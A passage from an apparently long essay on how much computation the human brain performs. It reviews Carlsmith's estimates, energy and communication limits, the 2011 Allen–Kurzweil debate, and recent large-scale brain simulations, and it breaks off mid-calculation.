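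A computation doesn't have to erase anything, though. If a program multiplies 3 by 5 and keeps only the 15, it has lost information, because the inputs could have been 1 and 15. If it keeps the 3 as well, anyone can recover the 5, and Landauer's minimum no longer applies. In principle a computer can run any program this way, with a modest increase in time and memory. Factoring the product of two primes loses no information either, yet factoring one such number of about 800 bits took some 900 years of processor time. So a computation that erases few bits can still require many FLOP.

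The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan both told Carlsmith that they expect the brain to erase a great deal of information anyway. When a rock flies at your head, Riedel said, trillions of photons reach your eye, and your brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding nearly all of that detail. Kaplan expects any computing system to erase about one bit per operation, because few systems do much with a bit before discarding it. Paul Christiano was less sure, pointing out that if evolution had found useful operations that erase nothing, brains might have relied on them from the start.

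A better argument for the ceiling is that the brain's machinery is wasteful. A cortical spike uses roughly 90 billion times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit, and it may carry only one bit along the axon. Christiano was confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Computing with almost no waste heat is also extremely hard. Michael Frank, who works on machines meant to do this, has said that they would make today's best chips look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. The brain seems a poor candidate because it is warm and noisy and depends on molecules drifting from place to place. Frank still thinks it's possible that some nearly waste-free process helps the brain compute, since so little is known about the details.

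Carlsmith notes that this argument barely depends on Landauer's principle. If the argument is that neurons are wasteful, there is no special reason to base the limit on the energy needed to erase one bit rather than the energy from one molecule of ATP. He still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Several estimates for detailed simulations exceed this ceiling, starting with the 2008 roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s for ion channels. Like the transistor model of a calculator, such simulations may really take that many operations. But if the ceiling holds, the brain's abilities can't depend on that much computation, and some program that uses less should be able to match them, though it may be hard to find.

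Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, applied the Landauer limit to single synapses. He used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is less than half the right value at body temperature. With the right value, and his assumption of 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, the limit is about 8 million erased bits per synapse per second. If every synapse needed its own Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, at 1.2 million FLOP/s and with 8-bit numbers, the brain would exceed that limit. Sandberg took the closeness of the two figures as a sign that synapses are efficient, but that follows only if a synapse does as much useful work as the equations do. He also cites a simple neuron model that loses about one bit with each spike. At one spike per neuron per second, the whole brain would then erase 10^11 bits a second, nearly eleven orders of magnitude below the limit. The true rate could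 be almost anywhere between that figure and the limit.

### Nerve impulses by the millimetre

Merkle got a much lower energy limit in 1989 by looking at one thing the brain certainly does, which is to send impulses along nerve fibres. Many fibres have a fatty coating called myelin with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Electrically, the membrane is a capacitor, which stores charge and which each impulse discharges. A small gap and the coated stretch next to it have a capacitance C of about 9 × 10^-13 farads, and the voltage V driving the discharge is about 0.11 volts. The energy of one jump is therefore

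½ × C × V² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

Merkle estimated that the brain uses 25 watts and assumed that 10 of those go to useful computation, which is enough for 2 × 10^15 jumps a second.

He converted jumps to synapse operations using the time a person needs to recognise an image, which can be a tenth of a second. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 in that time. It also travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a bit further. That makes at most one synapse per millimetre, or one synapse operation per jump. The brain can therefore do at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second, a fifth of the 10^16 he had calculated from synapse counts and firing rates.

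The weak step in Merkle's estimate is the assumption of one synapse per millimetre of fibre. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses had its own millimetre, the brain would contain 100 million kilometres of fibre. Even at a quarter of a micrometre thick, that fibre would fill about 5 litres, and the brain's volume is about 1.5 litres. Merkle also followed one signal along one path, but a spike spreads into every branch of the axon and reaches thousands of synapses. Counting those would raise his limit. It would be lower if he had included the energy that synapses use and allowed for fibres without myelin, which use more energy per millimetre than the small myelinated ones he assumed.

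Using the energy of a whole spike avoids this problem. Lennie's 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, at about 10^-19 joules each, come to 2.4 × 10^-10 joules, which includes the energy used in the branches and in the effects on receiving neurons. Merkle's 10 watts would power about 4 × 10^10 spikes a second. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, this gives 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 synaptic events a second, between a fiftieth and a fifth of Merkle's limit.

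Sandberg reports a similar calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who assumed 100 billion spikes a second at 10^-10 joules each and 10^15 synaptic transmissions a second at 10^-14 joules each. Spikes and transmissions would each take 10 watts, which together equal the brain's entire 20 watts. But keeping neurons and other cells at their resting voltage takes about 38% of the brain's energy, so at these energies per event, 10^15 synaptic events a second must be more than the brain can sustain. The same figure, 10^15, is the top of the range Carlsmith uses for synaptic events.

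### Traffic between neurons

Engineers measure a computer's speed at fetching data separately from its speed at arithmetic. One measure of fetching speed is traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The test builds a huge random network of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). The computer starts at one point, visits all its neighbours, then all of theirs, and so on. It does hardly any arithmetic and spends its time fetching data from scattered parts of memory.

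AI Impacts treated the brain as such a network, with neurons as vertices and synapses as edges. Each spike that arrives at a synapse traverses an edge. Its estimates of synapse counts and firing rates give about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain, or very roughly 10^14. In 2016 Sandberg expected some machines to reach that level soon.

The comparison helps show whether a particular machine's processors could pass messages as fast as the brain does, but it is much less informative about FLOP/s. To convert traversed edges per second into FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio between the two in eight leading supercomputers, which was roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every traversed edge per second. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

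But TEPS, applied to the brain, is another name for synaptic events per second. Multiplying it by 500 or 600 repeats the synapse formula, with the number of operations per event taken from supercomputers instead of from a model of a synapse. Engineers designed those machines for their owners' calculations, and the balance between arithmetic and communication in computers has shifted over time, so a different generation of hardware would give a different figure for the same brain.

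Christiano suggested comparing how many bytes per second the brain and a chip move. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of a spike matters to the millisecond, each spike carries about 10 bits, or roughly one byte, because it could have occurred in any of a thousand milliseconds. For 10^11 neurons that comes to 10^11 bytes a second, mostly over short distances. He guessed that only about 10^9 bytes a second travel across the brain. The V100 graphics processor moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. The chip moves more data than the brain in both comparisons, so perhaps the brain doesn't exceed the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s in computation either.

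This method assumes that a good engineer, or evolution, is probably about equally good at each part of a design. But how a brain compares with a chip varies widely from one part to the next. At one byte per synapse, the brain's memory equals that of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The brain's 20 watts, however, would run only a fifteenth of a V100, or 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Comparing different parts can therefore give answers more than five orders of magnitude apart. Carlsmith did not check any of the communication estimates and put little weight on them.

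### How Carlsmith combined the methods

| Method | FLOP/s | Weight Carlsmith gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling spikes, synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | The most; he finds it plausible |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Weak evidence that the first range isn't much too low |
| Scaling up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 | Less still, especially for the high figures |
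| Energy limit | No more than 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | Probably sound, but not airtight |
| Communication | Up to 10^14, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Little, because he didn't check it |

From this, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. These are degrees of belief that he did not calculate from the table with a formula, although 10^15 is the middle of his preferred range, counting in factors of ten.

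He also gives 10^15 as his median for the computation needed to run one particular type of brain-like model. This separate claim helps to explain the first. If there is an even chance that 10^15 is enough for a program that works somewhat like a brain, the chance must be at least as good when any kind of program is allowed.

In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) finds the reasons for going below 10^13 to 10^17 more compelling than the reasons for going above it. He lists many reasons for going above it, including finer timing, busier dendrites, more elaborate learning and higher firing rates. These tend to be true or false together, which makes it less likely that at least one is true than if they were independent. If molecules inside a synapse do a lot of computing that no simple rule can replace, the same is probably true of dendrites.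 If simple rules work in one place, they probably work in others. He also points out that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to get a representative sample. He suspects that the people he reached were more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists in general. Several of the experts thought that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition a person trained in, or wanting one's own research to be tractable. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, and he says repeatedly that neuroscientists have no consensus.

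### How independent the methods are

The methods in the table share many of their inputs. Spike counting and the TEPS estimate both start from the number of synaptic events per second, and Christiano's comparison in bytes uses the same average firing rate. That rate comes largely from the brain's energy supply, so when Merkle's or Meier's energy calculation roughly agrees with a spike count, that is partly because both use the same measurement. Lennie's figure for the energy of a spike supports both the low firing rates and the argument that the brain is too wasteful to exceed the ceiling.

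The people behind the estimates overlap too. Christiano suggested the comparison with the V100, argued for ten molecules of ATP per FLOP, and advised Open Philanthropy while Carlsmith was writing for it. Dario Amodei, another adviser, supplied the arguments that started the project, about modelling mechanisms and scaling up from regions. Merkle's retina estimate led him to 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain. He cited the agreement with Moravec as support, although he had taken advice from Moravec and reasoned in the same way.

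Carlsmith's trust in the methods isn't independent either. He believes the energy ceiling partly because the other methods mostly give lower numbers. That is a sensible way to form an overall opinion, but it means the ceiling shouldn't also count as separate evidence for those numbers.

The ranges are also so wide that they would probably overlap by accident. Published estimates start at about 10^12 and the energy ceiling is just below 10^22, a span of ten orders of magnitude. The range from spike counting covers four of these and the range from the retina covers eight. Any two ranges that wide must share at least two orders of magnitude within that span, so their overlap is no evidence that either is right. It would have been some evidence if each method had produced an answer to within a factor of ten.

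Two parts of the evidence seem largely independent of spike counts: the energy ceiling, in so far as it relies on thermodynamics and the brain's 20 watts, and what programs can already do with a known number of FLOP. Sandberg used the second kind of evidence against Paul Thagard's protein-based estimate of 10^23 operations per second. By 2016, a single graphics processor could transcribe speech fairly well. At the speed of about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s that Sandberg quotes for such a chip, it would be doing less than a ten-billionth of Thagard's total, and speech recognition is surely a larger share than that of what a brain does. Eric Drexler used the same idea in 2019 to estimate the computation of the whole brain. He assumed that speech recognition takes at least 0.1% of the brain and translation 1%, and got 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s respectively. Carlsmith lists these estimates without having checked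 them.

The combined evidence is fairly good against figures like 10^23 but doesn't help much in choosing between 10^14 and 10^17. That choice still depends mostly on how many operations are needed per synaptic event, and on whether a program needs to represent individual synapses at all.

### What later writers did with the number

By 2015, AI Impacts had collected several published estimates of the brain's FLOP/s and reported a median of 10^18. This is a thousand times Carlsmith's figure, but the two are different kinds of number. The median counts every estimate equally, regardless of its quality or the question its author was asking. Sandberg, who quotes the median, warns that comparisons in this area often mix unlike quantities. In a 2009 essay, he had used 10^22 to 10^25 "just to be on the safe side". Writers who want to be sure a computer is big enough will choose high numbers, and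 including those numbers in a survey as best guesses will push the median up.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, estimates how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality may exist by 2050. One of its two methods projects the supply of AI chips and converts their computing capacity into a number of minds, so a tenfold error in the computation per mind produces a tenfold error in the number of minds. The paper's estimate can tolerate such an error because its 95% interval already covers several orders of magnitude and because, in its forecast, demand limits the number of minds more than chip supply does.

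*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* takes its 10^16 from the middle of a range of 10^15 to 10^17. It cites the 2008 roadmap as one source for the range, but only the roadmap's crudest level, the population model at 10^15, falls within it. The paper calls the "brain-equivalent" a rough yardstick and warns that counts may be wrong by a factor of ten. The paper estimates that if humanity put all the energy it now uses into computing, it could run the equivalent of 2 billion brains. Using Carlsmith's 10^15 instead would give 20 billion.

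The choice of estimate can also reverse a conclusion. The paper says that the brain is still much more energy-efficient than current machines, for which it assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule. At 20 watts, 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s is 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, which would make the brain 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as the machines. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain would perform 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule and be half as efficient as the machines.

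Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, gave a far higher estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They read Carlsmith as giving a range of 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which makes their estimate look like the upper end of his.

Carlsmith did not give that range, which combines his separate statements that 10^15 is probably enough and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. The range makes 10^15 a minimum, but he thought the requirement was more likely than not to be at or below it. The middle of the range is 10^18, a thousand times his best guess. Also, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how much computation the brain performs, while Carlsmith estimates how much would be enough to match it.

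They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. The bottom of that range is about 10^16, so Carlsmith's best guess falls among the outcomes they considered unlikely. How much computation AGI needs also affects two of their other estimates, a 16% chance that running AGI would become cheap enough by 2043 and a 46% chance that chip and power production would grow enough.

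Their overall forecast depends on it less. They multiplied ten probabilities together and got 0.4%. If AGI needed so little computation that both of those steps were certain, the forecast would be the product of the other eight, about 5%. That is more than ten times their published figure, but still sceptical because of their doubts about algorithms, training, robots, regulation and war.

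## What Allen and Kurzweil agreed on in 2011, and why

In October 2011 Paul Allen and Ray Kurzweil argued in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* about when machines will overtake human intelligence. Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" around 2045, after which machines would be so much more intelligent than people that nobody can foresee what happens next. Allen, who had founded an institute for brain research in 2003, and his colleague Mark Greaves disagreed. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, accepted that it might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming". Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained a week later that their title played on his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, but that Allen seemed not to have read it. He also wrote that he and Allen appeared to agree on how much computation it takes to simulate the human brain functionally.

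### What each side said about quantity

The remark is a single sentence in brackets. Kurzweil reworked his reply a year later in *How to Create a Mind*, placing the remark after a forecast that a thousand dollars will eventually buy trillions of times the brain's computing power. He gave no figure for the brain's computing power in that passage. His own estimate was 10^16 calculations per second, which he had scaled up from programs that reproduce the functions of brain regions. The book's notes repeat that estimate and give 10^19 as his most conservative one.

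The passages of Allen's article that Kurzweil and other commentators quote contain no estimate of the brain's computing speed. Kurzweil wrote only that he and Allen appeared to agree, which isn't enough to credit Allen with any particular figure.

Allen and Greaves may have taken their estimate from Kurzweil. He complained that the only work of his they cited was a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and his estimate at that time was 2 × 10^16. If they did use his number, they agreed with him only in the sense that they didn't dispute it.

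Or they may have thought in classes of supercomputer, as many people in computing did. In 2008, researchers modelling the visual system on the Roadrunner supercomputer reasoned that because the brain has about a quadrillion synapses, human cognition calls for a petaflop machine (10^15 FLOP/s). Hans Werner Meuer, a co-founder of the Top500 list of the fastest supercomputers, thought that simulating the brain would take an exascale machine (10^18 FLOP/s) and expected one by 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade*. Kurzweil's 10^16 is ten times the lower figure and a hundredth of the higher. If Allen had a machine in this range in mind, the two men could have agreed loosely while differing by as much as a factor of a hundred.

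They could also have been talking about different programs. People who estimate the brain's computation by naming a class of machine usually mean a simulation that reproduces the firing of every neuron. Kurzweil's 10^16 is for a functional simulation, which may need far less. A critic who thought an exaflop machine could reproduce the brain's firing would have no reason to object to Kurzweil's figure, but his own estimate would be of a different quantity.

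### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves's main objection was that a singularity would need much better software as well as faster computers. They thought that writing this software required a scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire.

Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Progress therefore gets harder. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" predicts the opposite for information technology, because engineers use each generation of machines to build the next, so capacity grows exponentially. Allen and Greaves added that discoveries come at irregular intervals, and that a new theory can make scientists reconsider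 what they thought was settled.

The science writer Matt Ridley, discussing Kurzweil's 2012 book, cited Allen as an example of the fashionable view that the brain is almost too intricate to understand even in theory. That view is stronger than Allen's argument about the complexity brake, which concerns how long it will take to understand the brain, not whether it is possible.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that duplicating a brain would still require understanding it. They argued that someone with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still couldn't simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together,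 a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated.

Within days, Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, disagreed with Allen. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand, so the complexity brake need not delay a simulation. Kurzweil instead replied that Allen had misdescribed him, and that he had never proposed to scan a brain and simulate it from the bottom up without knowing how it processes information. In his view, researchers first have to learn how each type of neuron works and how the functional modules connect, and engineers can then use the methods they find. Kurzweil was therefore closer to Allen than to Cannon, since both he and Allen thought that a functional simulation has to start from knowledge of the function, though they disagreed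 about how soon anybody would have it.

Kurzweil's 10^16 is the computation needed once somebody knows what to program, so it applies only after researchers get past the complexity brake. If they can't and instead try to copy a brain neuron by neuron, the higher estimates for emulation apply, such as Kurzweil's own 10^19.

Building an AI from scratch avoids the brake, because nobody has to understand the brain. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion from 2011, thought that Allen concentrated too much on replicating human intelligence, as though that had to come first. Kurzweil made a similar point in passing when he wrote that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does the same things. The computation needed would then depend on the new design, and an estimate for simulating the brain is at best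 a rough guide to it.

Kurzweil answered the claim that progress would be slow by saying that people had said the same of the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen-year schedule, the project had collected only 1% of the genome, and it finished seven years later. This fits a sequencing rate that was doubling about once a year, since getting from 1% to 100% takes just under seven doublings. But sequencing is one task repeated three billion times, and everyone involved knew what the finished product would look like. Nobody can say what percentage of the brain's workings researchers understand today. Without such a measure, Kurzweil can show that brain scanners are improving exponentially, but he can't show that understanding of the brain is improving at that pace.

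### Repetition and the size of the genome

Kurzweil replied more directly that the brain is less complicated than Allen supposed because its structure is repetitive. He quoted Allen as writing that the brain is not like a computer with billions of identical transistors, since evolution and environmental factors have refined "every individual structure and neural circuit". Kurzweil called this impossible, arguing that the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for each circuit.

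Kurzweil's calculation starts from a genome of about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. Roughly half of that concerns the brain, which leaves about 25 million bytes for its design.

The notes to *How to Create a Mind* also reach a similar figure from the genes:

- 26,000 genes × 3,000 bases = 78 million bases, or about 20 million bytes at 2 bits per base
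- Bases work in groups of three. There are 64 possible groups but only 21 meanings, so each needs about 4.4 bits instead of 6, which reduces the total to about 15 million bytes
- Ordinary compression brings it below 12 million
- Adding the same again for the DNA that controls when genes are active gives about 24 million bytes

The last step is a guess, because Kurzweil assumed that the control regions hold as much information as the genes do. The total is also for the whole body, while his other figure of 25 million bytes is for the brain alone. The guess hardly affects the argument, though. To specify one connection, a blueprint would have to include enough information to identify the neuron at the other end, and picking one out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly 5 bytes. For 10^14 connections that comes to about 460 trillion bytes, almost twenty million times what Kurzweil allows for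 the brain. Even if he underestimated the genome's information tenfold, most connections must come from general rules rather than individual instructions.

However, Allen credited evolution "and environmental factors", and had not claimed that the genome specifies every connection. Kurzweil's paraphrase, in which each connection "is there by explicit design", leaves out the environment. Kurzweil did accept that experience adds significantly to the information in a brain, and answered that AI systems can learn from experience too. That is a fair answer for someone building a general learner, but it doesn't help a researcher work out what an adult brain's circuits do, because learning helped produce those circuits.

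Repetition in the brain's anatomy doesn't settle how hard the brain is to understand either. Kurzweil quoted Dharmendra Modha, who ran a brain-inspired computing group at IBM and hoped to find one standard circuit that the cortex uses everywhere with small variations. Researchers would need to work out such a circuit only once, but identical parts can do very different things depending on how they connect. The transistors in the 6502 microprocessor are all much alike, and Jonas and Kording's methods still failed to explain the chip. So Allen could be right that the brain will take a long time to understand, even if he was wrong to contrast it with a computer's identical transistors.

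The biologist PZ Myers had disputed Kurzweil's argument from the genome a year earlier. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes were supposed to equal about a million lines of code, at 25 bytes a line, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Myers objected that the genome specifies proteins and is not a program for a brain, which takes shape during development as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Deriving the brain from the sequence would require knowing how thousands of proteins fold and interact, and biologists knew only a small part of that.

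Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) concluded that the two men agreed that researchers have to examine the brain itself. They still disagreed about whether the size of the genome limits how complex the brain can be.

I think a compressed file makes the difference clear.

Kurzweil was right that the genome is a short file, but a short file can unpack into a long one only with the right program. For the genome, that program is the chemistry of a growing embryo, so Myers was right that the genome is no use to a programmer who can't simulate that chemistry.

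None of this affects estimates of operations per second, because a program's length doesn't limit how much computation it does. A design of 25 million bytes is equally compatible with a brain that needs 10^13 FLOP/s and one that needs 10^21. Kurzweil and Myers could therefore disagree about the genome without having to question the figure of 10^16.

### Whether software keeps up

The complaint that software lags behind hardware was already more than ten years old when Allen made it. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, had argued in his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto* that programs become slower and more bloated as processors become faster. Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument*, published by Edge, and agreed with one of Lanier's six objections, which was aimed at people who dismiss subjective experience. Their agreement had nothing to do with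 how much computation the brain needs, and Lanier's complaint about software would have been the same if that amount were a thousand times larger or smaller than Kurzweil thought.

Kurzweil's best evidence that software improves came from Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation. With the computers and methods of 1988, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Kurzweil quotes a breakdown in which faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

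Planning problems of this type are a favourable case because they can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, so anyone who invents a faster method can check at once that it gives the right answer. Allen doubted that people would know what to program in the first place, and a speed-up on a well-defined problem is not evidence against that.

The example also makes it harder to treat the amount of computation as settled while the software is still in dispute. If better algorithms can cut the work for one task by a factor of 43,000, the computation a task needs depends on the algorithm, and nobody yet has an algorithm for most of what the brain does. A saving of that size would reduce 10^16 to about 2 × 10^11, and an inefficient program could increase it by the same factor. Two people who disagree about whether the software will ever exist can still agree on a number, but only by making an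 assumption about software that neither has seen.

They also disagreed about Watson, the IBM system that had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* earlier in 2011. Allen called such systems brittle, unable to generalise and prone to nonsense outside their own areas. Kurzweil answered that Watson's areas included all of Wikipedia, and that it had picked up most of its knowledge by reading. More computing speed would not have resolved this disagreement, because a faster Watson would have given the same answers.

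### Other critics and the figure

A critic who doesn't dispute an estimate may believe it is about right, may grant it for the sake of argument to show that his objection would hold even then, or may not address it. These positions are easy to confuse when a proponent reports that his critics agree with him.

The philosopher John Searle grants that a computer could simulate the brain. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand a word, and Searle concludes that a computer following a program wouldn't either. In his 1980 paper, Searle also considered a program that reproduces every neuron's firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, one for each synapse, and said there would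 still be no understanding.

The amount of computation matters little to Searle's Chinese room argument. At one operation a second, the man in the room would need about 300 million years to carry out the 10^16 operations that Kurzweil allows for one second of thought, but Searle would draw the same conclusion about a machine that did them in real time. Kurzweil replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system does understand Chinese. He added that neurons follow rules too, so the argument would equally prove that brains understand nothing. Neither reply depends on the number of operations, because both are about what counts as understanding.

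Other critics dispute the trend in computing power. Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's laws are not physical laws and "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared them with the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas very well although nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison is weak, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil's law is a pattern in past data. Kurzweil himself said that the strongest case for it is the data, which go back to the 1890 US census. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, shared much of Kurzweil's ethical outlook but not his faith in exponential trends. These doubts are about when 10^16 calculations per second will become cheap, not whether they would be enough to simulate a brain.

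| Critic | Main objection | Position on the amount of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | People will understand the brain too slowly | Accept Kurzweil's figure, according to Kurzweil |
| Lanier | Software does not improve as hardware does | Does not depend on it |
| Myers | The genome is not a program for the brain | Does not depend on it |
| Searle | Running a program is not understanding | Grants any amount |
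| Dettmers | Kurzweil's figure ignores dendrites | Rejects it; at least 10^21 |

Dettmers is the clear exception, since his whole case against an early singularity rests on a higher number, 10^21. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* disputes that number. A note added in December 2025 disowns many details of its opening but expresses more confidence than ever in its main part, which examines where the number comes from. Penrose and Hameroff also reject the lower figure, because they place the computation inside microtubules. So proponents and critics don't always agree on the amount. Critics who think the obstacle is hardware contest it, while those who think it is software, biology or consciousness tend not to.

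### Why the figure was easy to agree on

One reason for the agreement is that most people who estimate the brain's computation start from similar synapse counts, as the Roadrunner researchers and Furber did. A critic who checked Kurzweil's figure against other estimates in 2011 would have found ones like these, and could reasonably have concluded that it was about right. But an agreement reached this way would be weaker evidence for the figure, because Allen and Kurzweil would both be relying on the same anatomy and the same assumption that synaptic events are the right thing to count.

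Kurzweil's tolerance for large errors also made agreement easier. In the 2011 reply, long parts of which appear in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he gave the brain about 100 trillion connections and the cortex about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms. A year later, in the book, he changed these figures to 100 to 1,000 trillion connections and 300 million pattern recognisers, but he kept the 10^16 estimate and the sentence about agreeing with Allen.

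A higher figure would not have helped Allen much either. Meuer said that the speed of the world's fastest computer was doubling every 13.2 months. At that rate, raising the estimate from 10^16 to 10^18 would have delayed Kurzweil's schedule by about seven years, a small part of the very long wait Allen expected.

Allen probably didn't dispute the figure, whatever it was, mainly because his objection was about understanding the brain. An objection about hardware would fail once somebody built a big enough computer, and in 2011 everyone could see bigger computers coming, but they wouldn't by themselves answer an objection about understanding. Conceding the computation let Allen argue that even a computer as fast as the brain would be useless without the right program, which is a better argument than saying computers are too slow. Kurzweil also benefited, because he could present the hardware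 as common ground and go straight on to software, which he does in the next paragraph.

Of the three explanations, this one has the most support in what the two sides wrote. Allen and Greaves said outright that running the software of the time faster wouldn't be enough. Shared inputs are a plausible explanation, but Allen gave no figure whose source could be traced. Tolerance for large factors is well documented for Kurzweil but only a guess for Allen.

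An opponent's admission is good evidence only when it weakens his own case, because then he would have denied the point if he could. A higher figure would have done little for Allen's case, so he had little reason to look for one. He did not contest 10^16, but this is only weak evidence that the figure is correct.

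## What brain simulations and AI systems show about the figure

In November 2011, a month after Allen and Kurzweil's exchange, Japan's K computer became the first machine to perform more than 10^16 floating-point operations a second, Kurzweil's figure for a functional simulation of the brain. Much faster machines have followed, and researchers have used some of them to simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain. AI companies have also built systems that do a good deal of what people do with their brains, without copying any neurons. The simulations are relevant to the estimates for emulation, and the AI systems to those for functional simulation.

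### The largest simulations

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. LineShine is the fastest supercomputer in operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*. They estimated the number of neurons in each small block of brain from MRI scans, and the chance of a connection between two blocks from scans that trace nerve fibres. The model uses simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses never change. They ran a normal and an epileptic version, and the neurons in the epileptic version fired in more irregular clusters. The computation took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't report how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so the slowdown is unknown.

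A year earlier, a Japanese and American team had simulated far fewer neurons in much more detail. They modelled the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Each neuron had hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who co-led the team, told the news site GeekWire that a second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate, and that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thought a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku.

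*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) projects that JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The researchers made such projections by having four graphics processors (GPUs) build their share of a huge network, without building the rest, and measuring the memory this took. Their largest working simulation had 230 million neurons and ran on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian machine.

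*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented run at human scale, a slightly older simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses at Fudan University in Shanghai. It used 14,012 GPUs, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The firing rate more than quadrupled but the run time less than doubled, so most of the time at the lower rate probably went to work that has to be done whether or not any neurons fire, such as updating every neuron at every step.

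Two earlier runs had more neurons. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion of them on Sequoia, an American supercomputer, and the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The neurons were simplified, meant for a chip that IBM was designing, and had only about 260 synapses each. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors, which took 50 days to simulate one second of activity.

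### Forty minutes on the K computer

The K computer is the easiest machine to compare with Kurzweil's estimate, because its speed was almost exactly his figure. In 2013 a team led by Markus Diesmann used 82,944 of its processors to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Largest neuronal network simulation to date achieved using Japanese supercomputer* (2013). One second of activity took 40 minutes. Scaling this up to a whole brain in real time gives:

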